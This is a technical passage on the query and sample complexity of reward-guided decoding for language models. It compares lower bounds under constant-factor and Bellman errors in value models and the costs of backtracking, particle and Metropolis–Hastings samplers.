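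The proof builds a family of targets, each with a hidden bit v. The first bit of an answer sampled from the target equals v with probability close to (1 + γ)/(2 + γ), which is 0.64 for γ = 0.8. V̂ gives the same value to both possible first bits, which implies a probability of 1/2 for each and is wrong by a factor of at most 1.4.

A sampler within 1/10 of the target must begin its answer with v at least about 54% of the time, so using the first bit of one run as a guess for v beats a coin toss. The rest of the proof shows that with too few queries, no algorithm can guess a random v that well. A sampler that uses so few queries therefore cannot be within 1/10 of every target in the family.

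To hide v, the construction gives each bit of a string a weight that depends on the bits before it. The estimated probability of a partial answer is the product of its weights, divided by a constant that makes the estimates at that length add up to one. This constant is the same for every target in the family, so it reveals nothing about v. For complete answers, the target's probabilities equal the estimates by definition. The true probability of a partial answer is the sum of the probabilities of its completions, and this sum can differ from the estimate for the partial answer.

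When the base model is uniform, reading V̂ gives the same information as querying these estimates, and samples from the base model contain no information about v.

### Blocks and altered weights

Both possible first bits have weight 1 + γ. The construction divides the remaining bits into blocks of 2k bits, where k is 2 log₂ T rounded up. The first k bits of each block are a selector, and the last k are a key. Each block has 2^k possible selectors, which is at least T². With T = 1,000,000, k is 40, and there are about 12,500 blocks, each with more than a trillion possible selectors.

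Selector bits have weight 1. Each selector has one correct key, and a key bit that departs from it has weight 0. If the key is correct, its last bit has weight 1 or 1 + γ, depending on the selector. For every partial answer at which a block starts, the construction randomly divides the selectors into three groups:

| Group of selectors | Share of selectors | Weight if the answer began with v | Weight if the answer began with the other bit |
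|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1/2 − ε | 1 + γ | 1 + γ |
| Marked | ε | 1 + γ | 1 for the first marked selector in the answer, 1 + γ for any later one |
| Low | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

(This ε is the share of marked selectors, not the Bellman error.)

The two sides differ only at marked selectors. A marked selector has the same weight as a high one after v, but after the other bit, the first marked selector has the same weight as a low one, which lowers the answer's weight by a factor of 1 + γ.

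Nearly every answer on the side without v should lose this factor, so that the side with v has 1 + γ times as much total weight. If there are r blocks, the probability that an answer contains no marked selector is at most about e^(−εr), where ε is the marked share. Since r is about T/(4 log₂ T), an ε of order log T/T makes this probability small. In the proof, ε is 4·ln(48/γ)·k/T. For T = 1,000,000 and γ = 0.8, this is about 0.00066, and fewer than one answer in 3,000 avoids every marked selector. The side with v then has nearly 1.8 times the total weight of the other side, which gives v its probability of 0.64.

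### Why V̂ stays within a constant factor

An answer loses the factor 1 + γ at most once. The remaining weight of a partial answer is the sum, over all its completions, of the product of the weights still to come. A partial answer's true probability divided by its estimated probability equals its remaining weight divided by the average remaining weight at that length, where the average uses the estimated probabilities. So if all partial answers of the same length have similar remaining weights, every estimate is close to the true probability.

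At the end of a block, some partial answers with a correct key throughout have no loss ahead of them, because they began with v or have already passed a marked selector. These all have the same remaining weight, F. The others may still lose one factor of 1 + γ, so their remaining weight is between F/(1 + γ) and F. The true and estimated probabilities therefore differ by at most a factor of 1 + γ. In the middle of a block, the estimate does not yet include the weight on the block's last bit, which can add another factor of up to 1 + γ. Multiplying the two factors gives R = (1 + γ)².

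This is why the construction treats the first marked selector differently from later ones. If every marked selector reduced the weight, the two sides could differ by much more than a factor of 1 + γ. Because the first is exempt, they differ by only a single factor, spread over thousands of blocks. A sampler needs this factor before it chooses the first bit, but the factor appears in V̂ only as small differences much later in the answer.

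### Why one query cannot test many blocks

Without the keys, an algorithm could test thousands of selectors at once by querying a long string. The query would return the product of all the weights along the string, which could reveal how many blocks had weight 1 + γ.

The keys prevent this. An algorithm that jumps past a block without finding its key has about a 1 in 2^k chance of guessing the key. If it guesses wrong, the estimate is 0, and the algorithm learns only that at least one key bit was wrong. To get a useful reply, it must work down from the start of the answer. For example, it can find a key one bit at a time by checking which choice has a positive estimate. When it reaches a new block, it already knows the weights of all the earlier blocks on that path, so it tests at most one new selector with the next reply.

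Exact scores for complete answers do not remove this restriction. An algorithm that guesses a complete answer will almost always get a score of 0. If it instead builds the answer block by block, the final score provides only the weight of the last block, because the algorithm already has the weights of the others.

Golowich and colleagues prove this by comparing any algorithm with a modified copy that never skips a block. Whenever the original would skip one, the copy assumes the reply is 0 and continues. The two runs differ only if a blind guess at a key succeeds. Over q queries, this happens with probability at most q/2^k, which is tiny because 2^k is at least T² and q is much smaller.

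### How much each query reveals

A query in the middle of a key gives no information about v, because it reveals only key bits, whose distribution does not depend on v. A query at the end of a block shows whether the selector has weight 1 or 1 + γ. The fraction of selectors with the larger weight is 1/2 if the answer began with v, and 1/2 − ε if it began with the other bit and has not yet passed a marked selector.

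Each test is therefore like tossing a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/2 or 1/2 − ε. The KL divergence between the two cases is about 2ε², which is of order (log T/T)². Detecting a difference of ε between two averages takes on the order of 1/ε² observations, because the random variation in an average of q tosses shrinks only like 1/√q, so the number of tests needed grows roughly quadratically in T. With T = 1,000,000 and γ = 0.8, the two probabilities are 0.5 and about 0.49934, and telling them apart reliably takes millions of tests.

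Earlier tests change these probabilities because the groups have fixed sizes. An algorithm that has found many selectors with the larger weight in one block should expect fewer among those left. The effect is small because the number of queries is at most one hundredth of the number of selectors. Golowich and colleagues show that the two probabilities always stay between 1/3 and 2/3 and differ by at most 10ε. One query therefore still gives information of order ε², whatever the earlier replies were.

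The information from different queries adds up, even when the algorithm uses earlier replies to choose later queries. After q queries, the KL divergence between the replies for v = 0 and the replies for v = 1 is at most of order qε². Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, so the distance between the two sets of replies is at most of order ε√q. The algorithm therefore guesses v correctly with probability at most

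1/2 + O(ε√q) + q/2^k

where O(ε√q) means at most a constant times ε√q. Since ε is of order log T/T, the middle term stays small unless q is of order T²/log² T. With fewer queries, no algorithm can guess v as often as an accurate sampler would.

The log² T in the bound comes from the length of the blocks. Each block needs about T² selectors and T² possible keys, because with far fewer an algorithm could test every selector in a block or guess the keys. This requires order log T bits per block, which limits the number of blocks to about T/log T. With more blocks, a smaller share of marked selectors would be enough to produce the same total difference, so the limit keeps ε at order log T/T.

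The random assignment of groups and keys only needs to have independent values at any q points, because the algorithm makes only q queries. The bound therefore holds even if the algorithm is told that the target is in a particular class of about exp(T⁴) distributions, although a small enough known class allows fewer queries.

### The size of the bound

The next table leaves out all constants and uses natural logarithms. The last column also leaves out the logarithmic factors in the upper bound.

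| Answer length T | Cost with exact values, T | Lower bound with a constant-factor error, T²/log² T | Upper bound, T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 470 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,200,000 | 100,000,000 |

At T = 1,000, the lower bound is about 21 times the computation needed with exact values. Using base-2 logarithms would reduce the bound from 21,000 to about 10,000, so these figures are only a guide to how the computation grows.

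The constants in the proof are much less favourable. At T = 1,000 and γ = 0.8, the formula for ε gives a marked share of about one third, which an algorithm could detect after roughly ten tests. Even at T = 1,000,000, an algorithm needs only about 25,000 tests to guess correctly 54% of the time. The argument counts one query per test, so it cannot rule out samplers that use more than about 25,000 queries, whereas the simpler argument with one unknown string already gives a lower bound of a million. The theorem therefore establishes how the number of queries grows for very long answers, but it does not give a useful minimum for the lengths that language models usually write.

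The size of the error in V̂ also affects which samplers the bound covers. With γ = 0.05, V̂ is always within about 10% of V*, and the bound still grows like T²/log² T, but it applies only to samplers that must come within 0.006 of the target. The total variation theorem does not rule out a sampler that uses such an accurate V̂ and needs less computation to come within 1/10 of the target.

A second theorem from Golowich and colleagues allows larger errors in the output, measured by the KL divergence of the target from the sampler's distribution. If this divergence may be as large as K and γ is a fixed constant, the number of queries must still be at least of order

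T² / (K² · log² T)

on some targets. To prove this, they join a number of independent hard targets proportional to K, each with its own hidden bit. The divergence is spread over these hidden bits, so the sampler must have a small error on at least one of them. That bit belongs to a target of length proportional to T/K, and applying the first argument to it gives the bound. For a fixed K, the cost is therefore still nearly quadratic. If K grows like √T, the bound falls to about T/log² T, which is less than the cost of sampling with exact values.

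This divergence averages over answers from the target, while the shortfall in the KL-regularised objective averages over the sampler's own answers, so the second theorem does not bound the shortfall. The first theorem does bound it, because Pinsker's inequality implies that a total variation distance above 1/10 gives a KL divergence above 0.02 in either direction. A sampler that far from the target therefore falls short by more than 0.02β.

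## When do errors in scoring partial answers make the cost exponential?

If V̂ is always within a constant factor of V*, sampling takes about T² queries. In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Youheng Zhu and Yiping Lu show that the number of samples can grow exponentially with T if the Bellman error stays constant as answers get longer. These results are consistent because a small Bellman error at every step can add up to an exponentially large gap between V̂ and V*, which the constant-factor bound rules out.

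### What the sampler may do

In Zhu and Lu's model, each step of an answer has B possible values. The sampler can draw a next step from the base model after any partial answer, as often as it likes and in any order. Computation is measured by the number of draws. The sampler has all of V̂ in advance, and reading it does not count. V̂ is exact on complete answers, so the target is the usual reward-tilted distribution.

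The sampler may return an answer only if it has drawn a next step at every partial answer leading to it. Ordinary decoders always meet this condition because they generate the answers they return.

The step ratio L is the largest factor by which V̂ can rise or fall in a single step, and ε is V̂'s Bellman error. If L is finite, no tilt weight can be zero, so the results cover pass/fail rewards only if failed answers have some small positive weight.

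Zhu and Lu state two lower bounds for samplers that must come within total variation distance 1/3 of every target:

- If V̂ satisfies only the limit on the step ratio, some targets require on the order of L^(2T/3) draws.
- If V̂ also has Bellman error at most ε, some targets still require on the order of (1+ε)^(2T/3) draws.

With L = 2 and T = 100, the expression in the first bound is about 10^20. If the Bellman error is 0.01, the expression falls to 1.9, even though V̂ may still double or halve at any step.

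### A secret in the first two thirds of the answer

The proof of the first bound resembles the earlier hidden-string argument. Let L = 2 and T = 30, and suppose the base model writes 30 random bits. Choose a secret 20-bit string u. V̂ equals 1 for every partial answer of up to 20 bits. With each further bit, V̂ doubles if the answer starts with u and halves otherwise. A complete answer therefore has weight 1,024 if it starts with u and 1/1,024 otherwise.

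The base model starts an answer with u only once in 2^20 (about a million) draws. But those answers have 2^20 times the weight of the others, which offsets their rarity, so answers drawn from the target start with u slightly more than half the time.

For general L, each early step multiplies the number of possible secrets by L, while each late step multiplies the weight ratio by L². The two totals balance when the early part is twice as long as the late part, which gives the exponent 2T/3.

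A sampler within 1/3 of this target must return an answer starting with u at least 1/6 of the time. Zhu and Lu use Yao's principle to show that this takes many draws. By this principle, a randomised algorithm's worst-case performance cannot be better than the average performance of the best deterministic algorithm on randomly chosen inputs. They therefore choose u uniformly at random and consider a deterministic sampler that visits at most Q of the 20-bit strings.

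By the union bound, the probability that any of these strings is u is at most Q/2^20. The sampler cannot return an answer starting with u unless it has visited u, so Q must be at least 2^20/6, or about 175,000. In general, Q must be at least L^(2T/3)/6.

Rejection sampling on complete answers takes about 524,000 draws on average for the same target. V̂ saves very little here because it does not distinguish u from any other string until the sampler has found u.

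### Two gaps in the written proof

The argument above assumes that the strings the sampler visits are independent of u, which can fail because V̂ depends on u and the sampler has all of V̂. The sampler could search V̂ for the one 20-bit string after which the scores double, using computation that the bound does not count, and then visit only that string. About 30 draws would satisfy the rule against guessing. The proof as written therefore does not establish the bound for samplers that can read V̂ freely.

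One way to repair the counting argument is to allow the sampler to evaluate V̂ only at partial answers it has visited, which is how guided decoders normally use it. The argument then works because V̂ is always 1 up to length 20, and each score beyond that length tests a single candidate for u.

The bound also holds when the sampler has unlimited access to V̂, if the secret string u is encoded in the base model instead. Suppose that from bit 21 on, V̂ doubles at every step if bit 21 is 1 and halves at every step if it is 0, whatever the first 20 bits were. The base model always writes 1 after u and 0 after any other 20-bit string. V̂ is now the same for every u, so reading it reveals nothing about u. The sampler can recognise u only by drawing the bit that follows it, and it again needs about 175,000 visits.

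The other gap appears when ε is small. To get the second bound, Zhu and Lu repeat the construction but replace L with 1+ε and also set B, the number of possible next steps, to 1+ε. For ε = 0.1, each step would have 1.1 possible values, which is impossible.

The bound still holds if only about (2T/3)·log₂(1+ε) of the early steps are random bits and the base model always writes 0 at the others. This leaves (1+ε)^(2T/3) possible secrets, up to rounding. In the last third of the answer, V̂ rises by a factor of 1+ε at each step after u and falls by the same factor after any other string, so the Bellman error never exceeds ε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.1, nine random bits give 512 possible secrets, and the sampler must visit at least 85 of them.

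This version doesn't use most of the early steps, and using them gives a much stronger bound. Suppose the answer starts with 21 random bits, which allow about 2.1 million possible secrets, and V̂ drifts up or down over the other 79 steps. The drift gives a weight ratio of 1.1^158, about 3.5 million, so samples from the target still start with u more than half the time. The sampler must now visit about 350,000 strings instead of 85.

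If a step is a whole sentence, the secret can fit in the first sentence, and V̂ can drift over all T−1 remaining steps. The lower bound then becomes (1+ε)^(2(T−1))/6, up to rounding, which is about 26 million for T = 100 and ε = 0.1. A constant Bellman error can therefore increase the computation needed by more than the exponent 2T/3 suggests.

### How many particles are enough

Zhu and Lu also prove an upper bound for a particle method, which extends N partial answers in parallel and copies or drops each one according to how its score has just changed. Its output is within total variation distance δ of the target if

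N ≥ L^6 · T · (1+ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

Each particle takes T steps, so the total number of draws is N·T. With L = 2, T = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 12 million particles and 1.2 billion draws. That many particles is always enough under the two conditions, but many targets will need far fewer.

The sixth powers come from how errors spread through the particles. With a finite number of particles, copying and dropping introduces a small bias at each step, and later steps can amplify it. How much they amplify it depends on q, which compares how much the scores are expected to grow from different partial answers of the same length. Under the two conditions, q is at most L²·(1+ε)^(2(T−t)) at step t. The bias from that step is then at most q³/(2N). Cubing q produces the sixth powers, and adding the biases over T steps gives the formula.

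Another method generates complete answers with guidance from V̂, then accepts or rejects each one using Metropolis–Hastings correction. Zhu and Lu analyse an idealised version that knows the exact average of V̂ after each possible next step. It needs at most about (1+ε)^(2T) rounds, multiplied by a factor that grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks.

The table compares how the bounds depend on the Bellman error for T = 100. It leaves out all the other factors, such as L^6.

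| Bellman error ε | Lower bound, (1+ε)^(2T/3) | Metropolis–Hastings correction, (1+ε)^(2T) | Particle method, (1+ε)^(6(T−1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.07 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 370 |
| 0.05 | 26 | 17,000 | 4 × 10^12 |
| 0.1 | 575 | 190 million | 4 × 10^24 |

At ε = 0.1, the published lower bound and the particle bound differ by a factor of more than 10^21. The stronger lower bound for sentence-sized steps nearly matches the middle column. This suggests that much of the exponent in the last column probably comes from the particle method or its analysis.

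### Where polynomial growth ends

Zhu and Lu emphasise Bellman errors of order 1/T. With errors this small, the factors in the table stay below a constant however long the answer is. For example, at ε = 1/T the particle factor is always below e^6, about 400.

The computation can stay polynomial in T even when errors are somewhat larger than 1/T, so 1/T is not a sharp threshold. If ε = c·ln(T)/T for a constant c, then (1+ε)^T is at most T^c. The lower-bound factor is then at most T^(2c/3), and the particle factor is at most T^(6c). With c = 1 and T = 1,000, ε is about 0.007, seven times larger than 1/T, and the two factors are at most 100 and 10^18. The particle bound is too large here to be a useful guarantee in practice, but it still grows only polynomially in T.

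In the worst case, the cost grows exponentially with T when ε stays above some positive constant as answers get longer. If ε shrinks, but more slowly than log T/T, the lower bound still eventually exceeds every fixed power of T, though it can grow more slowly than an exponential in T. At ε = 1/√T, for instance, the lower-bound factor is roughly e^(2√T/3).

In practice, a value model's accuracy is more likely to stay fixed than to improve as answers get longer. A Bellman error of 0.01 gives a lower-bound factor of 1.9 over 100 steps, but about 6 × 10^28 over 10,000 steps. Reading V̂ only at the end of each sentence makes T much smaller, and errors in the middle of a sentence then have no effect. However, V̂ can change more over a sentence than over a token, which raises L.

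### Why a constant-factor error costs less

A uniform value error of R allows a Bellman error as large as R² − 1 at every step. A lower bound for value models V̂ with Bellman errors this large shows only that some of them require exponentially many queries, so it doesn't rule out sampling with about T² queries when the uniform value error is R.

Suppose a model generates T random bits and every complete answer has the same reward, so V* is 1 everywhere. Suppose also that V̂ is correct for the empty answer and for complete answers, but is 2 for partial answers that end in 1 and 1/2 for those that end in 0. The uniform value error is then 2. After any bit except the last two, V̂ is either 2 or 1/2, and its average one step later is 1.25. The Bellman error is therefore 1.25/0.5 − 1 = 1.5.

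These errors do affect a sampler that simply follows V̂, which writes a 1 about 80% of the time instead of half the time. For T = 100, the lower-bound factor at this Bellman error is about 3 × 10^26, and the particle bound above requires more than 10^240 particles. Zhu and Lu prove a second particle bound for value models with uniform value error R:

N ≥ L^6 · T · R^6 / (2δ)

Here L = 4 and R = 2, so about 130 million particles are enough for δ = 0.1. The number of particles grows only in proportion to T, and the total number of draws grows like T², as in the near-quadratic bound from Golowich and colleagues.

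The second bound is smaller because the intermediate scores cancel. When the particle method extends a partial answer s to a complete answer y, it multiplies the score changes along the way. Their product is

τ(y) / V̂(s)

All the scores between s and y cancel, so the product, averaged over the base model's completions of s, equals V*(s)/V̂(s), which is always between 1/R and R. In the example, the errors never build up, even though V̂ may be too high after one bit and too low after the next.

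In the hard family, the scoring errors do build up. At the secret string u, V̂ is still 1, while V* is (1+ε)^(T/3). From there, each V̂ score is below the average score one step later by the same factor. Each of these gaps is within the limit set by ε, but they accumulate because they are all in the same direction.

The uniform value error of this family is R = (1+ε)^(T/3), so its lower bound of (1+ε)^(2T/3) equals R². The second particle bound grows like R^6, so neither bound is exponential in T unless R is. The second particle bound also nearly implies the first. A Bellman error of ε keeps R below (1+ε)^T, and substituting (1+ε)^T for R in the second bound gives the first bound multiplied by at most (1+ε)^6.

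### Is a small Bellman error the only way to avoid exponential cost?

Sub-exponential complexity is sometimes possible without a small Bellman error, so Zhu and Lu's description of a small error as "the only setting in which sub-exponential complexity can be achieved" does not hold in general. The example with random bits is one counterexample, and the hard targets that Golowich and colleagues use for their near-quadratic bound are another. On those targets, with γ = 0.8 and long answers, V̂ has a Bellman error of about 0.4 at the end of every block, but the random walk that Hayes and Sinclair refined still samples from them in about T² queries.

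Zhu and Lu make the same distinction in an appendix to their paper, where they say that a constant uniform value error needs no restriction of order 1/T. They add that this does not contradict the lower bound because the two results rest on different assumptions. The claim is correct in a narrower form. If we know only the step ratio and Bellman error of V̂, we cannot rule out exponential computation unless the Bellman error shrinks as T grows. The lay summary of *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* for the 2026 ICML conference makes only the safer claim that polynomial computation is enough when the error at each step is sufficiently small.

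Even an exponentially large uniform value error can be harmless. Suppose V̂(s) equals V*(s) multiplied by 2 for every step that remains after s. At the start of the answer, V̂ is too high by a factor of 2^T, and the Bellman error is 1 throughout. But the scores of all partial answers of the same length are wrong by the same factor, so a sampler that compares only answers of the same length behaves exactly as it would with V*. When L is fixed, an exponentially large R is therefore necessary for exponential computation but not sufficient.

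How V̂ is trained affects which kind of error is likely to be small. Zhu and Lu point out that fitting V̂ to the weights of sampled completions estimates V* directly, so it corresponds more naturally to uniform value error. Other methods, borrowed from reinforcement learning, reduce the Bellman error by training V̂(s) to agree with the scores one step later, but small biases at each step can accumulate over a long answer. Neither approach guarantees a small error on every partial answer.

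Comparing V̂ with the weights of actual completions can reveal accumulated error that step-by-step checks miss. In the 30-bit example, V̂ is 1 at the start, but almost every completion from the base model has weight 1/1,024. A few dozen completions would show that the scores contain a large error, but they would almost certainly not include the secret string, where V̂ is too low by a factor of 1,024.

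## What do the bounds mean for guided decoding?

Many guided decoders replace V* with V̂ in the next-step rule. They choose each step a after s with probability proportional to π_ref(a | s)·V̂(sa) and never go back to change a step. This method, step-by-step reweighting, needs few calls, but its output distribution can be far from the target even when every score is nearly right. Other samplers reach the target with the same V̂ if complete answers have exact scores, but they need more calls.

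### How small errors add up

Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the base model writes T symbols, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and an answer is acceptable if it contains no c. The target therefore writes a and b with probability 1/2 each. Suppose V̂ is 10% too high for partial answers that end in a and exact for all others, so the uniform value error R is 1.1. Step-by-step reweighting never writes c, but it writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524.

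In 400 symbols, the target produces 200 a's on average and the sampler 209.5, both with a standard deviation of about 10. A normal approximation puts the total variation distance at 0.37. For example, 33% of the target's answers contain at least 205 a's, compared with 69% of the sampler's. The excess of a's grows in proportion to T, while the standard deviation grows like √T, so the distance at first grows like (R − 1)√T. It is 0.19 at T = 100, 0.66 at T = 1,600 and 0.98 at T = 10,000.

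Scores that lag by one step can do even more damage. Another of their examples uses the earlier random-bit target, in which each 1 multiplies the tilt weight by e and 73% of bits are 1 on average. V̂(s) equals the true value of s without its last bit. Every score is within a factor of 1.86 of the true value, but V̂ is the same for both possible next bits, so the sampler draws from the base model as if there were no reward. With 100 bits, its total variation distance from the target is about 0.99. If the reward is the fraction of ones and β = 1/T, the sampler's average reward is 0.5 instead of 0.73 and it falls short on the KL-regularised objective by 0.12, however long the answer is.

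The √T in the first example appears because the KL divergences between next-step distributions add up over an answer, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half their sum. Each divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the scores. In the example, the divergences add up to 0.45, so the total variation distance is at most 0.48.

Madhow, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove an upper bound with the same growth. They take the squared error in log V̂, average it over the base model's partial answers at each length, and add the averages. If r/β always lies between −B and B, the total variation distance is at most

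(e^(2B)/2) · √(sum of the average squared errors)

If the base model in the example writes only a and b, B can be as small as log 1.1 and the bound is 0.82. But with rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.2, the factor in front of the square root is about 11,000, so the bound is useful only when the scores are extremely accurate.

In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu base their bound on the Bellman error ε instead, and prove that step-by-step reweighting is within 2Tε of the target. For T = 400, the bound is below 1 only if ε is less than 0.00125. In the example with a's and b's, ε is about 0.05, so the bound is about 40 and gives no information.

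The distance can grow in proportion to Tε, though. Suppose the base model writes random bits and V̂ is 1 after either first bit, so the sampler picks 0 or 1 with equal probability. From then on, V̂ rises by a factor of 1+ε at each step if the first bit was 1 and falls by the same factor if it was 0. With T = 400 and ε = 0.001, the target starts with 1 about 69% of the time, so the distance is 0.19, roughly a quarter of the bound of 0.8. The Bellman errors again accumulate in one direction, so V̂ is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 at the first bit, the only step where the error affects the sample.

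Step-by-step reweighting doesn't amplify errors if V̂ is the exact value function for some other tilt weight, because it then samples exactly from the target that the other weight defines. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the distance from the intended target then depends on the error in V̂ but does not grow with T. They offer this as an explanation for why, in experiments, value models designed to have this property guided generation better than models trained separately to predict values.

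### Backtracking

The errors in these examples come from the decoding method, since V̂ contains enough information to reach the target. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with VGB, their version of the 1989 random walk with deletions. The walk starts at the empty answer. When it is at a partial answer s, each move works as follows:

1. With probability 1/2, stay at s.
2. Otherwise, give each possible next step a the weight π_ref(a | s)·V̂(sa), and give the option of deleting the last step the weight V̂(s).
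3. Choose one of these options with probability proportional to its weight.

The walk can only add a step at the empty answer and can only delete one at a complete answer. If the walk is at a complete answer after a fixed number of moves, the sampler returns that answer. Otherwise, it starts again.

Errors in V̂ don't bias the result. If we multiply all the weights at s by π_ref(s), the link between s and sa has weight π_ref(sa)·V̂(sa) in both directions. A random walk with symmetric weights spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete answer y has only one link, with weight π_ref(y)·τ(y) = Z·π*(y), so in the long run the walk visits complete answers in exactly the target's proportions.

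In the earlier two-step example, 11 has tilt weight 5, the other answers have weight 1, and V̂ is 2 instead of 3 after a first step of 1. When the walk moves from this prefix, it goes to 11 with probability 0.5, to 10 with probability 0.1 and back to the start with probability 0.4. In the long run, it spends 2/7 of its time at complete answers and 5/8 of that time at 11, which matches the target distribution. Step-by-step reweighting returns 11 with probability 5/9.

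V̂ still determines how quickly the walk settles. With a uniform value error of R, about T²·R⁴ moves are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Both examples above have R below 2, so once complete answers have exact scores, VGB reaches their targets in a polynomial number of moves.

The guarantee is much weaker when V̂ is accurate only on average over the target. In that case, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB gives most of the target's answers a reasonable chance of appearing, but they don't bound the total variation distance. For example, with T = 100 and average ratios of at most 1.5 between V̂ and V*, at least 90% of the target's answers appear with no less than 1/108,000 of their target probability. The number of moves grows like T⁵ and comes to about 10^15 in this case, before constants and logarithms. They did not try to minimize this number.

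### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo, the standard particle method, keeps N partial answers and never deletes a step. It begins with N copies of the empty answer and repeats three operations until the answers are complete:

1. Extend each partial answer s by a step a from the base model.
2. Give the result the weight V̂(sa)/V̂(s).
3. Draw N partial answers from the pool, with replacement and in proportion to their weights.

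After the last step, it returns one answer from the pool, again in proportion to weight.

In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich and colleagues bound the distance of the output from the target. Let C be the step-level coverage, and let χ²_t be the χ² divergence between the true distribution of prefixes of length t and the one that V̂ implies. The total variation distance is at most

√(C/N) · (T + √χ²_1 + … + √χ²_(T−1))

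In the example with a's and b's, C is 1.5 and each χ² is about 0.0023. At T = 400, the expression in brackets is 419, and the formula gives about 26 million particles for a distance of 0.1. Errors in V̂ contribute only 19 of the 419, and the other 400 would remain if V̂ were exact.

A few prefixes on which V̂ is far too low can make the χ² divergence infinite. A second bound by Golowich and colleagues treats such prefixes as lost and adds their probability to the error. If V̂ is zero on 0.01% of the target's prefixes at each length, this adds at most 0.04 to the error over 400 steps. Adding particles cannot recover the answers that begin with those prefixes, because the method drops any prefix whose score is zero.

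A run also produces an estimate Ẑ of Z, which the sampler can use to remove most of the bias. Ẑ is V̂ at the empty answer times the average weight in the pool at each step. For every complete answer y, the product of Ẑ and the probability that the run returns y has an average of exactly Z·π*(y). So if the sampler keeps each run with probability proportional to Ẑ and otherwise starts again, the returned answers follow the target. In practice, Ẑ has no convenient upper limit, so the sampler must cap the probability at 1, which leaves a small error when Ẑ is unusually large.

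With a uniform value error of R, N must grow in proportion to T, up to logarithmic factors, and this version needs about R²·log(1/δ) runs to come within δ of the target. Halving δ therefore adds little computation, whereas under the bound above it requires four times as many particles.

### Metropolis–Hastings correction

Zhu and Lu keep step-by-step reweighting but correct the finished answers. Their sampler works as follows:

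1. At each partial answer s, draw a pool of next steps from the base model and choose one in proportion to V̂.
2. Divide the average of V̂ over the pool by V̂(s), and multiply these ratios over the whole answer to get its correction factor.
3. Make the first finished answer the current one. Replace it with a later candidate with probability equal to the candidate's correction factor divided by the current one's, or with certainty if that ratio is above 1.
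4. Return the current answer after a set number of candidates.

The correction factor measures how often an answer should appear relative to how often step-by-step reweighting produces it. In the two-step example, with exact averages instead of pools, it is 1.125 for answers that start with 1 and 0.75 for the others. A candidate that starts with 1 always replaces the current answer, but one that starts with 0 replaces an answer that starts with 1 two-thirds of the time. After many candidates, the probability of 11 rises from 5/9 to the correct 5/8.

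A pool gives only a rough estimate of the average, but this doesn't bias the long-run result, because the method can treat the pool as part of the candidate, which makes the ratio in step 3 exact. Poor estimates do slow the method down, because their errors multiply over T steps. Zhu and Lu therefore use pools of about T² draws, which keep each average within a relative error of about 1/T.

The guarantee for this sampler assumes a Bellman error of order 1/T, and the example with a's and b's shows why a constant value error isn't enough. At T = 400, the logarithm of the correction factor has a standard deviation of 0.95, so the sampler doesn't need many candidates. At T = 40,000, the target produces about 20,000 a's and step-by-step reweighting produces about 20,950, with a standard deviation of 100. The sampler can only return an answer that step-by-step reweighting has produced, so it would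 need more than 10^16 candidates to come within 0.1 of the target. VGB avoids this problem by correcting errors during generation, and T² is 1.6 billion at this length.

### The costs on one footing

Published computation bounds for the same method can differ by a factor of T because papers count different operations. In the next table, one call means drawing one next step and reading its score. The table omits logarithmic factors in T and all factors that depend on R, coverage or the step ratio. Every row assumes exact scores for complete answers.

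| Method | Assumed accuracy of V̂ | Total calls | Parallel rounds | Growth as the permitted error δ shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGB as published | R is bounded | T³ | T² | log(1/δ) |
| VGB, staying longer at complete answers | R is bounded | T² | T² | log(1/δ) |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, average-case bound | χ² is bounded at every length | T³ | T | 1/δ² |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, worst-case bound | R is bounded, or ε is of order 1/T | T² | T | 1/δ |
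| Sequential Monte Carlo, rejecting whole runs | R is bounded | T² | T | log²(1/δ) |
| Metropolis–Hastings correction with pools | ε is of order 1/T | T³ | T | log(1/δ) |
| Metropolis–Hastings correction with exact averages | ε is of order 1/T | T × number of possible next steps | T | log(1/δ) |

Zhu and Lu's comparison uses T³ moves for VGB, which is the published version's total. Golowich and colleagues use T² for the same method, which is the length of one run and also the total with Hayes and Sinclair's improvement.

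The two bounds for a single run of sequential Monte Carlo differ because they rest on different assumptions about the accuracy of V̂. Zhu and Lu assume that V̂ is accurate on every partial answer, and their N grows like T. Golowich and colleagues assume accuracy only on average over the target, and their N grows like T². Each particle takes T steps, so the totals grow like T² and T³. If R is bounded by a constant, the near-quadratic lower bound means that no method can do much better than T² on every target.

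Metropolis–Hastings correction with pools takes T³ calls because each of the T steps uses about T² draws. If each step is a single token, the sampler can instead read V̂ for every possible next token and compute the average exactly. With ε = 1/T, about 32 candidates are then enough for δ = 0.01, so the total number of calls grows only in proportion to T. This is consistent with the near-quadratic bound because the hard targets used to prove that bound have a constant Bellman error. But with a large vocabulary, reading every score can take more calls than drawing a pool. For example, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is larger than T² whenever an answer has fewer than 316 steps.

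A user waiting for one answer may care more about parallel rounds than about total calls. Sequential Monte Carlo can extend all its particles at once, so an answer of 1,000 steps takes about 1,000 rounds. Metropolis–Hastings correction also takes about 1,000 rounds, because its candidates don't depend on the current answer, so the sampler can generate them all at once. VGB must finish each move before it starts the next, so the same answer takes on the order of a million rounds. The first two methods need enough hardware to process thousands or millions of partial answers together.

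### Limits of particle methods

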